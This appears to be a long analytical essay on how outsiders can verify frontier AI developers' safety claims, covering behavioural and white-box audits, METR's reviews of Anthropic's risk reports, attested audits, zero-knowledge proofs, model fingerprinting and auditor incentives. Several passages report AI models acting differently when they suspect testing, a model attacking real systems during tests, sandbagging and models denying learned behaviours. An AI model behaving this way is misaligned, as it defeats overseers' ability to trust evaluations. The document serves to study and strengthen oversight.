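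Deeper access gives a checker two ways around the problem. With white-box access, she can find the internal pattern associated with the model suspecting a test, suppress it, and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more. The other way is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper published by OpenAI, describes taking conversations that users had with an existing model, removing identifying details, and having a new model respond in the same situations. Such a test should be hard to distinguish from ordinary use because the conversations are real. But only the developer has them, so an outsider cannot repeat the test without the developer's help.

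Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested, so an outside tester's bad results are more reliable than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied replays of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. It recommends that testers treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

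### Can behavioural tests support what governments ask for?

In their May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu draw a conclusion about regulation from the difficulty of detecting a well-hidden objective. They compare the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments seem to rely on with the access that independent testers routinely get, and call the difference the audit gap. All seven instruments they examine closely have this gap. Singapore's voluntary testing scheme has the smallest, because behavioural tests can settle many of the claims it covers, such as limits on bias.

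They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. As a modest remedy, they propose that laws limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and that existing voluntary access arrangements also cover probes, experiments that alter a model's activations, and comparisons of the model before and after training.

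One difficulty is that the argument also applies to white-box evidence. A probe may find no sign of deception because it targets the wrong pattern, just as a behavioural test may include the wrong questions. Seth and Sankarapu partly accept this, since they say that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap. White-box evidence would then make concealment harder but not impossible, and would differ from behavioural evidence only in degree.

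The argument also depends on how well the model hides. Mythos 5 attacked people's systems during tests, and it continued to do so in AISI's replays, even though it could have behaved well. *AuditBench* gives another reason for caution, since black-box tools found many behaviours that the models had learned to deny. For hidden abilities, as opposed to hidden aims, the password experiments suggest that a tester who can retrain the model has a good chance of bringing them out.

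None of these replies helps with a model that conceals its objective well, which is the kind regulators have most reason to fear. Discovering badly hidden objectives does not reveal how many well-hidden ones exist. The paper is therefore right that a law should not accept passed behavioural tests as proof that a model has no hidden objective. The paper also says that such tests are often adequate for narrower claims with less at stake.

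A developer can also avoid the difficult claim by arguing that its model lacks the relevant abilities, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This only partly avoids the problem, because a model might deliberately underperform when tested.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Even a checker who knew everything about a model would miss much of what can go wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies. In such an audit, as the paper defines it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks the developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards.

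They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some details are legitimately secret and many of the rest require an expert to interpret. A reader of a system card could have every number and still not know whether the result applies to real use. Other industries deal with this by letting a trusted outsider see the private material and publish a conclusion, but most outside assessments of AI now rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

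The proposal covers four sources of harm: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine a company's software, computing hardware and decision-making together. If they examined only one of these, they could make what the paper calls an abstraction error, treating a part or a simplified version of something as if it were the whole.

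The security-test incidents of 2026 show how such an error could happen. The models reached real companies' systems partly because a contractor had left an internet connection open. An auditor who examined only the models' weights would not have found the open connection, and one who examined only the contractor's set-up would have missed the models' tendency to carry on. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case made a similar complaint about tests that covered only the model.

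Auditors can easily miss models that a company uses only internally. An auditor might correctly find that the company's public chatbot refuses to write malicious code, then wrongly conclude that the company has the risk under control, unaware that a version without safeguards against writing such code is editing the company's own software.

Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues grade them by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The level is meant to show readers how much the auditor accepted on the company's word.

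| Level | Access and scope | What auditors take on trust | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Much of what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at the company's risks | Less of what the company tells them | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
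| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to detect deception | Nothing that would allow the company to deceive them in a way that matters | Not yet feasible |

At the higher levels, auditors might need the model's internals, records of training and of how the company used its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. The proposal also includes ways to protect secrets during an audit and rules to keep auditors independent of the companies they examine.

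The top level is extremely ambitious. Even after more than a century of practice, financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are free of serious misstatement. To rule out deception by an AI developer, an auditor would have to know that she had seen every relevant model and computer. This is another claim that something does not exist, in this case a relevant model or computer she hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot projects to find out whether audits can reach this level.

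An audit also goes out of date. A developer may change a model, its instructions or the software around it within days, and users may start using it in new ways. The paper therefore recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. For example, a finding that "version 2.1 refuses these requests with filter A switched on" would lapse on the day the developer replaced the filter, even if nobody had found a fault in the new one. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as a company's safety culture periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts.

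### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some outsiders have already had much more access than the public. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible". It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other materials, and METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

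METR also found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. These findings gave some help to other readers, who could see that text was missing but not whether it would have changed their minds. Both the report and the review went through several revisions, which probably improved them but also made it hard for a reader of the final texts to see which objections METR raised and Anthropic fixed.

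METR documented its next review more clearly. In March 2026 it published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one covering the report as it stood on 11 February and the other a version of 3 March, with an appendix setting out the differences (METR, 2026). METR had again seen the unredacted report, including five passages left out of the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had also read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, whereas ordinary readers of a system card have no chance to ask any.

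METR had more objections this time. It thought the report generally presented evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely the assessment would have been to detect a dangerous model.

Two sides can accept every test result and still reach different conclusions if they disagree about the assessment's sensitivity, meaning the share of dangerous models it would catch. A pass is weak reassurance if the assessment would miss most of them. Test results don't reveal sensitivity, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes it hard to know. An outsider therefore has to examine how the developer ran the tests, and preferably try them on models with known faults, as Marks and colleagues did.

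In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. It again published an original and an updated review. The updated review came out before Anthropic's revised public report, which METR expected to match the changes it had reviewed in content but not necessarily in wording. METR promised to publish another review if the final text contained anything that materially affected its opinions. It also tried to point out where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so that readers could tell which conclusions they had to take on trust.

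These reviews began with an argument the developer had written. METR could question the argument and ask for more information, but Anthropic chose what to assess and supplied the evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote the assessment itself, using non-public information from several companies. METR considers this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements in which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval.

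But the companies kept considerable control. They could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies could also withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the use of their information, so readers of the published report cannot tell whether another company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

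## Can a claim be checked without revealing secrets?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, it read passages that Anthropic had cut from the public versions, and other readers had to take METR's word that the cuts were reasonable. Developers will always have good reasons to keep some things from the public, but a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons.

Safeguards are the clearest case for secrecy, because a developer that publishes the phrases its filter looks for tells attackers which phrases to avoid. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes other information a developer may want to protect. Training data can contain personal information, which European data protection law may forbid the developer from sharing. Design and training methods are trade secrets. The paper cites an estimate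 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a published method can save a rival a lot of money.

Outside evaluators also have secrets to protect. When they test a model through the developer's interface, their questions pass through the developer's servers. If the developer keeps the questions and trains on them, later models will score well from memory. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves. And published descriptions of safety tests may end up in training data, where models can learn what a safety test looks like.

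Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need the model's weights, while the developer wants to see the test questions so that it can dispute a bad result.

Any of these reasons can become an excuse. A developer may keep its training data private because the data would expose it to copyright claims. It may be vague about model versions so that it can give evaluators a cautious version and customers a more useful one. To outsiders, both look like ordinary confidentiality. It helps to ask what an attacker or a rival would gain from the missing detail. Neither would usually gain from knowing the number of questions in a test or the score that would have counted as a failure. It also helps to ask whether the developer will show the material to anyone. Fear of attackers is a reason not to publish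 a weakness, but a much less convincing reason to withhold it from an auditor who has promised secrecy and can store files safely.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

A trusted intermediary sees the secret material and tells everyone else what to conclude. Governments and AI companies relied on this arrangement in the first week of December 2026, when they warned the public about flaws in encryption without describing them.

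Anthropic published a different discovery in full at the start of that week, on Monday 30 November. It was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers who review such advances. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the results, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than attacks already known. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, made its own assessment and remained confident in them. Any cryptographer who doubted these assessments could read Anthropic's results and redo the work.

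The second warning came on Wednesday. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The agency did not say which systems were affected or what the discoveries were, according to Paoletto (2026) in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Readers could not tell whether the warning was about Monday's paper. On Thursday, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

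Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cleared up part of the confusion later that day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery involved different algorithms from Monday's, and that it "is new, and that discovery is valid". He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on Saturday that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

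The public could reasonably conclude that the weaknesses were real, because two competitors reported them and specialists in two governments vouched for them. The companies also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, a lot of work that they would be unlikely to take on if they didn't believe the weaknesses were real.

But these confirmations were not independent. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and the US government had learned of it from the companies. His reported remarks don't make clear whether British cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves. If they relied on the NSA's judgement, they would have repeated any mistake in it. The NSA also has its own interests, since it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones.

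Outsiders could not judge how serious the weaknesses were, because the public did not learn which algorithms had them, how much easier an attack had become, or whether the two companies had found the same thing. An engineer deciding which of a bank's systems to replace first would have needed at least the names of the algorithms. She would also have struggled to reconcile the companies' target of 2027 with the NCSC's existing deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, which the NCSC kept and insisted was not optional. Investors also had to guess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

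Withholding the method seems justified, because these weaknesses affect systems that people use. In July, Anthropic described two other attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, but its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) noted that neither affected any production system. It is harder to see why the companies also withheld the exact dates of the December discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside can check that without the dates.

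Whether the companies could have proved more depends on the kind of attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that a full attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. The company would not have to release the code, because a sceptic could generate a new pair of keys, send it the public one and wait for it to reply with the private one. An attack that only saves some work cannot be demonstrated this way. A proof that software can check would help, but Green warns that human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. In either case the companies would have had to name the algorithm, which they and the US government had decided not to do.

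### Methods that rely less on trust

Intermediaries can make mistakes or have interests of their own, so researchers have looked for ways to check a claim with mathematics or hardware.

| Method | What it can show | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | That a file has not changed since a certain date | The hash function, and that nobody prepared several files |
| Attested audit | That a known program ran on a particular model and gave this result | The chip, its manufacturer and the program |
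| Zero-knowledge proof | That a known program gave this result on hidden data | The mathematics and the program |
| Statistical fingerprint | That two services probably run different models | That the service treats the checker's prompts like any others |

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

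Suppose an evaluator wants to show that she did not adjust her test after seeing the results. She writes the questions and the pass mark in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. Then she runs the test. Later she releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and see that it matches. Without the random number, readers could test guesses about a file's contents before its release. If they suspected that it contained only "passed" or "failed", for example, they could hash both words and see which hash matched.

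Commitments take little computation, even for the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill two terabytes, which a computer can hash in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The hash also serves as a version number. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators can tell whether they tested the version that customers get. A hash is more reliable, because a developer can reuse an old identifier for a new model.

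A developer can still cheat by publishing hashes of many different predictions and later opening only the correct one. The remedy is a public list of commitments and a rule that the developer must open all of them. A hash also shows only that a document existed by a certain date, not when it was written. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published hashes of their findings on 5 December, readers could later have confirmed that the companies had those results by then, but not whether they had waited a week or six months before telling the government.

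### One test, from sealed weights to signed result

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip. The computer's owner cannot normally read or change what happens inside it, and the chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and co-authors, 2025) uses such environments to test AI models when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other.

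Suppose that a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, and that an auditor has 300 secret requests to test it with. A simplified version of the audit would go like this:

1. Both sides read the audit program, which loads a model, sends it the requests, marks the answers and releases only the score. Each side computes the program's hash.
2. A computer starts the program inside the sealed environment. There the program creates a pair of keys, one for locking data and one for unlocking it, and the unlocking key never leaves.
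3. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash and the locking key. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hash with their own.
4. The developer locks its weights with the key and sends them in. The auditor does the same with her requests. Neither can open the other's file.
5. The program unlocks and hashes both files, then runs the test.
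6. It releases a signed result: the model with this hash refused 297 of the 300 requests in the file with that hash.

This method solves the mutual privacy problem for tests that a program can mark, because the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the requests. If the developer also serves the model from a sealed environment, a customer can ask for an attestation to check that she is talking to the audited version. But a human tester who improvises has to see the model's answers, so the method suits fixed sets of questions better than open-ended attempts to break a safeguard.

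Schnabl and co-authors showed that such an audit is feasible on a modest scale by building a prototype and running common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta has published. Larger models need graphics chips, some of which now have sealed modes too. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for the larger models they tested, up to 70 billion parameters. Speed is therefore unlikely to stop developers from using this method.

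Physical security is a bigger concern. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They used it to extract the keys that chips use to sign attestations. A developer with such a key could sign any result it liked. The attack requires access to the machine, which a developer has if it runs the audit in its own data centre. Both sides would do better to use a computer that neither controls.

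### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) illustrates the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof convinces a reader that the program ran and that the answer was 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. To produce the proof, software breaks the program into very simple steps and expresses each as an equation linking the computer's state before and after the step. The proof shows that all the equations hold.

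For an AI model, the secret numbers would be the weights. The developer commits to them with a hash, and the proof shows that a model with those weights produced a certain answer to a certain question. The reader doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, but producing the proof takes the developer extra computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving the answers to 300 questions one after another would take about three days. Frontier models are far larger than the one tested and may write thousands of words before they answer.

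The best test of the method so far comes from outside AI. In March 2026, Google claimed to have designed circuits (lists of operations for a quantum computer) that would let an early machine break a common kind of encryption in as little as nine minutes. Google wanted to keep the circuits from attackers. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, a zero-knowledge proof would let others verify the claim without seeing the circuits. The program behind the proof ran each secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any output was wrong, and counted the resources used. If all 9,024 outputs are correct, we can be 95% confident that a circuit's error rate is below about 0.03%.

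Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of an apparently better circuit. Google's verification software accepted the proof, but the circuit was a fake. Google's program used one lookup to decide which counter to increase and another to carry out the operation, so an operation with an invalid code was carried out without being counted. As a result, a circuit that used almost six million of the most resource-intensive operations appeared to use none. A second bug let the circuit erase data in a way that a real quantum computer cannot. The bugs did not affect Google's science, and the company fixed its program.

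The fake proof relied on bugs in Google's program, not on a flaw in the mathematics. It correctly showed that the program had run and produced those numbers, but the program did not measure what readers thought it measured. An audit program in a sealed chip can have the same kind of fault. Trail of Bits found the bugs because it could study Google's code, which is a strong argument for publishing the checking program even when the data stays secret.

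Google's circuits stayed secret for only about two months. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had reproduced and improved them by 2 June. Two months can still be valuable if people use them to replace weak encryption. The December weaknesses may not stay secret for long either because, according to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

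### Is the deployed model the audited one?

An audit provides little information about a product if the developer then sells a different model. Attestation can rule this out only where the whole service runs in sealed hardware, and few customers can demand that. Comparing the models' statistical fingerprints is easier. A language model can answer the same question in different ways, and how often it gives each answer is characteristic of that model. Suppose the audited model, asked to name an animal, answers "elephant" 40% of the time, and the deployed model does so 25% of the time. Ten answers from each would rarely reveal the difference, but 300 from each almost certainly would. Checkers can also spread the comparison over many questions.

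Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. They also tried it on commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Of 31 combinations of provider and model, 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the providers were cheating, because a provider may compress a model to save money, and the change may be harmless. A match is weaker evidence, because a small change that affects only rare requests would hardly alter the frequencies. A dishonest provider could also recognise the checker's prompts and send only those to the audited model. For a secret model, the checker also needs reference answers from the audited version, which an attested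 audit could record.

### The right test

A developer could use all of these methods and still mislead its readers. OpenAI's o3 looked no better than o1 on the easier version of the virology test. Attested audits using that version would have produced a valid signature for each model and the same false impression of no progress. A signature would also be valid if the audit used poor prompts or too few attempts, or if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

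Seth and Sankarapu argue that a safety claim is fragile when outsiders cannot repeat the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind. Sealed chips and zero-knowledge proofs ease the first problem by letting outsiders rely on a check they cannot repeat. They do nothing about the second, and may even make it harder to notice, because readers cannot judge requests they never see and a cryptographic signature looks impressive. An auditor could reduce this problem by committing to all 300 requests in advance and afterwards publishing 20 of them, chosen by public lottery. Readers could then judge the sample, and the other 280 would remain usable.

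### Agreements between states

Governments that negotiate limits on weapons face the same problem with more at stake. If each side fears that the other will cheat, each has a reason to cheat first, so a limit that nobody can check may fail as soon as one side becomes suspicious. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

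Nuclear weapons inspectors also have to check things they are not allowed to see. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed sending neutrons through a warhead onto detectors that its owner has secretly preloaded with the opposite of the expected pattern. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns cancel out and the inspectors see a uniform field, whereas a fake leaves visible differences. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on which warhead, so the owner cannot prepare one set to fit a fake.

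Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to inspect, because training a frontier model takes large buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would take about 29 days to reach that limit. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can therefore calculate the most computation it could have done in a given period. But they cannot tell from the number of chips or the electricity bill whether the site trained a new model or served customers with an old one.

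Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to detect undeclared training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was using, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, ask the developer to show which declared run each fingerprint came from, and repeat parts of the training to check. If a secret run had used 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so Shavit's proposal also requires tracking chip sales. Seth and Sankarapu cite a broader scheme for AI agreements that adds site inspections, personnel measures and information sharing. They point out that such measures mostly cover the infrastructure around a model and don't establish what the model itself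 would do.

A limit on computing power also weakens with time. If the power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth of that in two years. Countries would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady, and would eventually have to inspect much smaller sites.

Some promises have almost nothing to do with computing power. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions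 made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, and neither government published terms for verifying any of these promises.

The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be especially hard to check. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval can use the same chips and model as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step after inspectors leave. Logs of each approval might help if sealed hardware recorded them, but a government would have to let a rival examine records of its military operations. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as involvement, since an officer who approves 200 targets an hour takes part in every decision but has an average of only 18 seconds for each.

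## Who should check, and who should pay?

AI developers mostly choose who checks them. They also decide how much the checker sees, and some pay for the work. Each of these arrangements can make the findings more favorable to the developer, even without a bribe. Under New START, by contrast, neither government could replace the other side's inspectors with friendlier ones.

### Five kinds of checker

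| Checker | What it knows | What it depends on | How others could silence or capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Its own test results and classified intelligence | Ministers, and often the developer's goodwill | A new government changes its mission, or a developer stops lending it models |
| Private auditor | How to examine records and controls | Fees from clients | The client hires someone else, or offers it more profitable work |
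| Non-profit evaluator | How to test frontier models | Donors, and access from developers | Developers withhold access, cut its reports or hire its staff |
| Rival developer | How such models are built and how its own have failed | Access to a competitor's model | Companies go easy on each other |
| Academics and users | How the product behaves in public | An account, and their own time or grants | The developer closes the account or threatens to sue |

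Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but politics can change what they look for. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new tasks included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An institute with no legal power to demand access to a model also has to stay on good terms with the company that grants it.

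Non-profit evaluators have the same problem. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its *Frontier Risk Report*. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An evaluator that didn't depend on good relationships with companies might have left out those claims too, so it is hard to tell how much readers missed.

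Rival developers train frontier models themselves, so they know a great deal about how these models fail. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, and that some people think competition makes this unlikely. But rivals have already reviewed each other on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment and published the results. If such reviews became routine, a company might exaggerate a competitor's faults, or overlook them in the hope of similar treatment. Leniency would be harder to detect, because the reviewed company would complain only about exaggeration.

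Outsiders who investigate a developer without its permission have no contract that lets it delay or edit their findings. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki could publish before OpenAI had acknowledged the episode, but they could study only what the agents had left in public.

### Why the client's choice matters

An auditor who depends on clients has a reason to please them. Suppose that honestly reporting a failure gives her a 50% chance of losing a client whose future business is worth $400,000 in profit, an average loss of $200,000. If she signs a false pass instead, she has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $1 million, an average loss of only $50,000.

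This incentive reverses if discovery becomes more likely than 20%, because the false pass is then the more expensive choice. It also reverses if the client can't choose or dismiss the auditor, because honesty then costs her nothing and even a small chance of discovery is enough to deter a false pass. Probably few auditors make this calculation deliberately, but the same pressure can affect many small judgements, such as whether a weak test is good enough or whether a worrying result belongs in the summary.

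### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried both remedies at once. Certain industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

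Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, instead of letting each plant pick its own, and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but measurements at the same plants showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people with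 honest ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired, paid and checked can change what they report. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because it introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. A government that copied only the central pool might not get the same result.

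### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who hopes for another contract faces much the same temptation as a pollution auditor. But a pollution audit is easier to check, because a second auditor can measure the same gas from the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. If the two readings are far apart, one of them is probably wrong. A second team could also rerun a random tenth of an AI auditor's tests, which would expose invented scores. Rerunning tests would be less useful for checking the conclusion that a model is safe enough, because honest experts can disagree about that.

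METR and Anthropic had such a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Much of the confidential evidence behind METR's wider assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about them, so a back-check can't settle this kind of dispute.

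Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many companies. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, enough to reveal a suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and few organisations can examine them, so a lottery might keep giving a developer the same evaluator. Auditors would also gain access to the secrets of one competitor after another. And an assigned auditor could still achieve little if the developer refused her access to the model. For the same reason, Gujarat's system depended on a regulator with legal powers.

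### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Financial auditing took a different approach after Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, so Andersen could have lost both sources of income if it had audited Enron strictly.

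In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also put a committee of the company's board, instead of its managers, in charge of hiring the auditors. Members of an audit team had to wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a company they had audited. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board, so no audit firm can threaten its budget by leaving.

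Companies still pay their own auditors, though. The board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the share across all audits is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct.

The oversight board also had a leak. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. A body that inspected AI auditors would face a similar risk, since it and the firms it inspected would need people with the same rare skills.

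The Enron case is especially relevant to consultancies that check AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of its evaluators. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators not depend on it financially, and a firm as large as Accenture may well meet that condition. But the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets the stricter condition that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they examine. Given the partnership, Accenture probably does not meet this condition.

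### Who checks whom in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Both have since made agreements with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for a time.

| Developer and evaluator | Agreed work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six researchers assess models, safety practices and incidents | Anthropic can demand cuts in set categories, but cannot veto publication |
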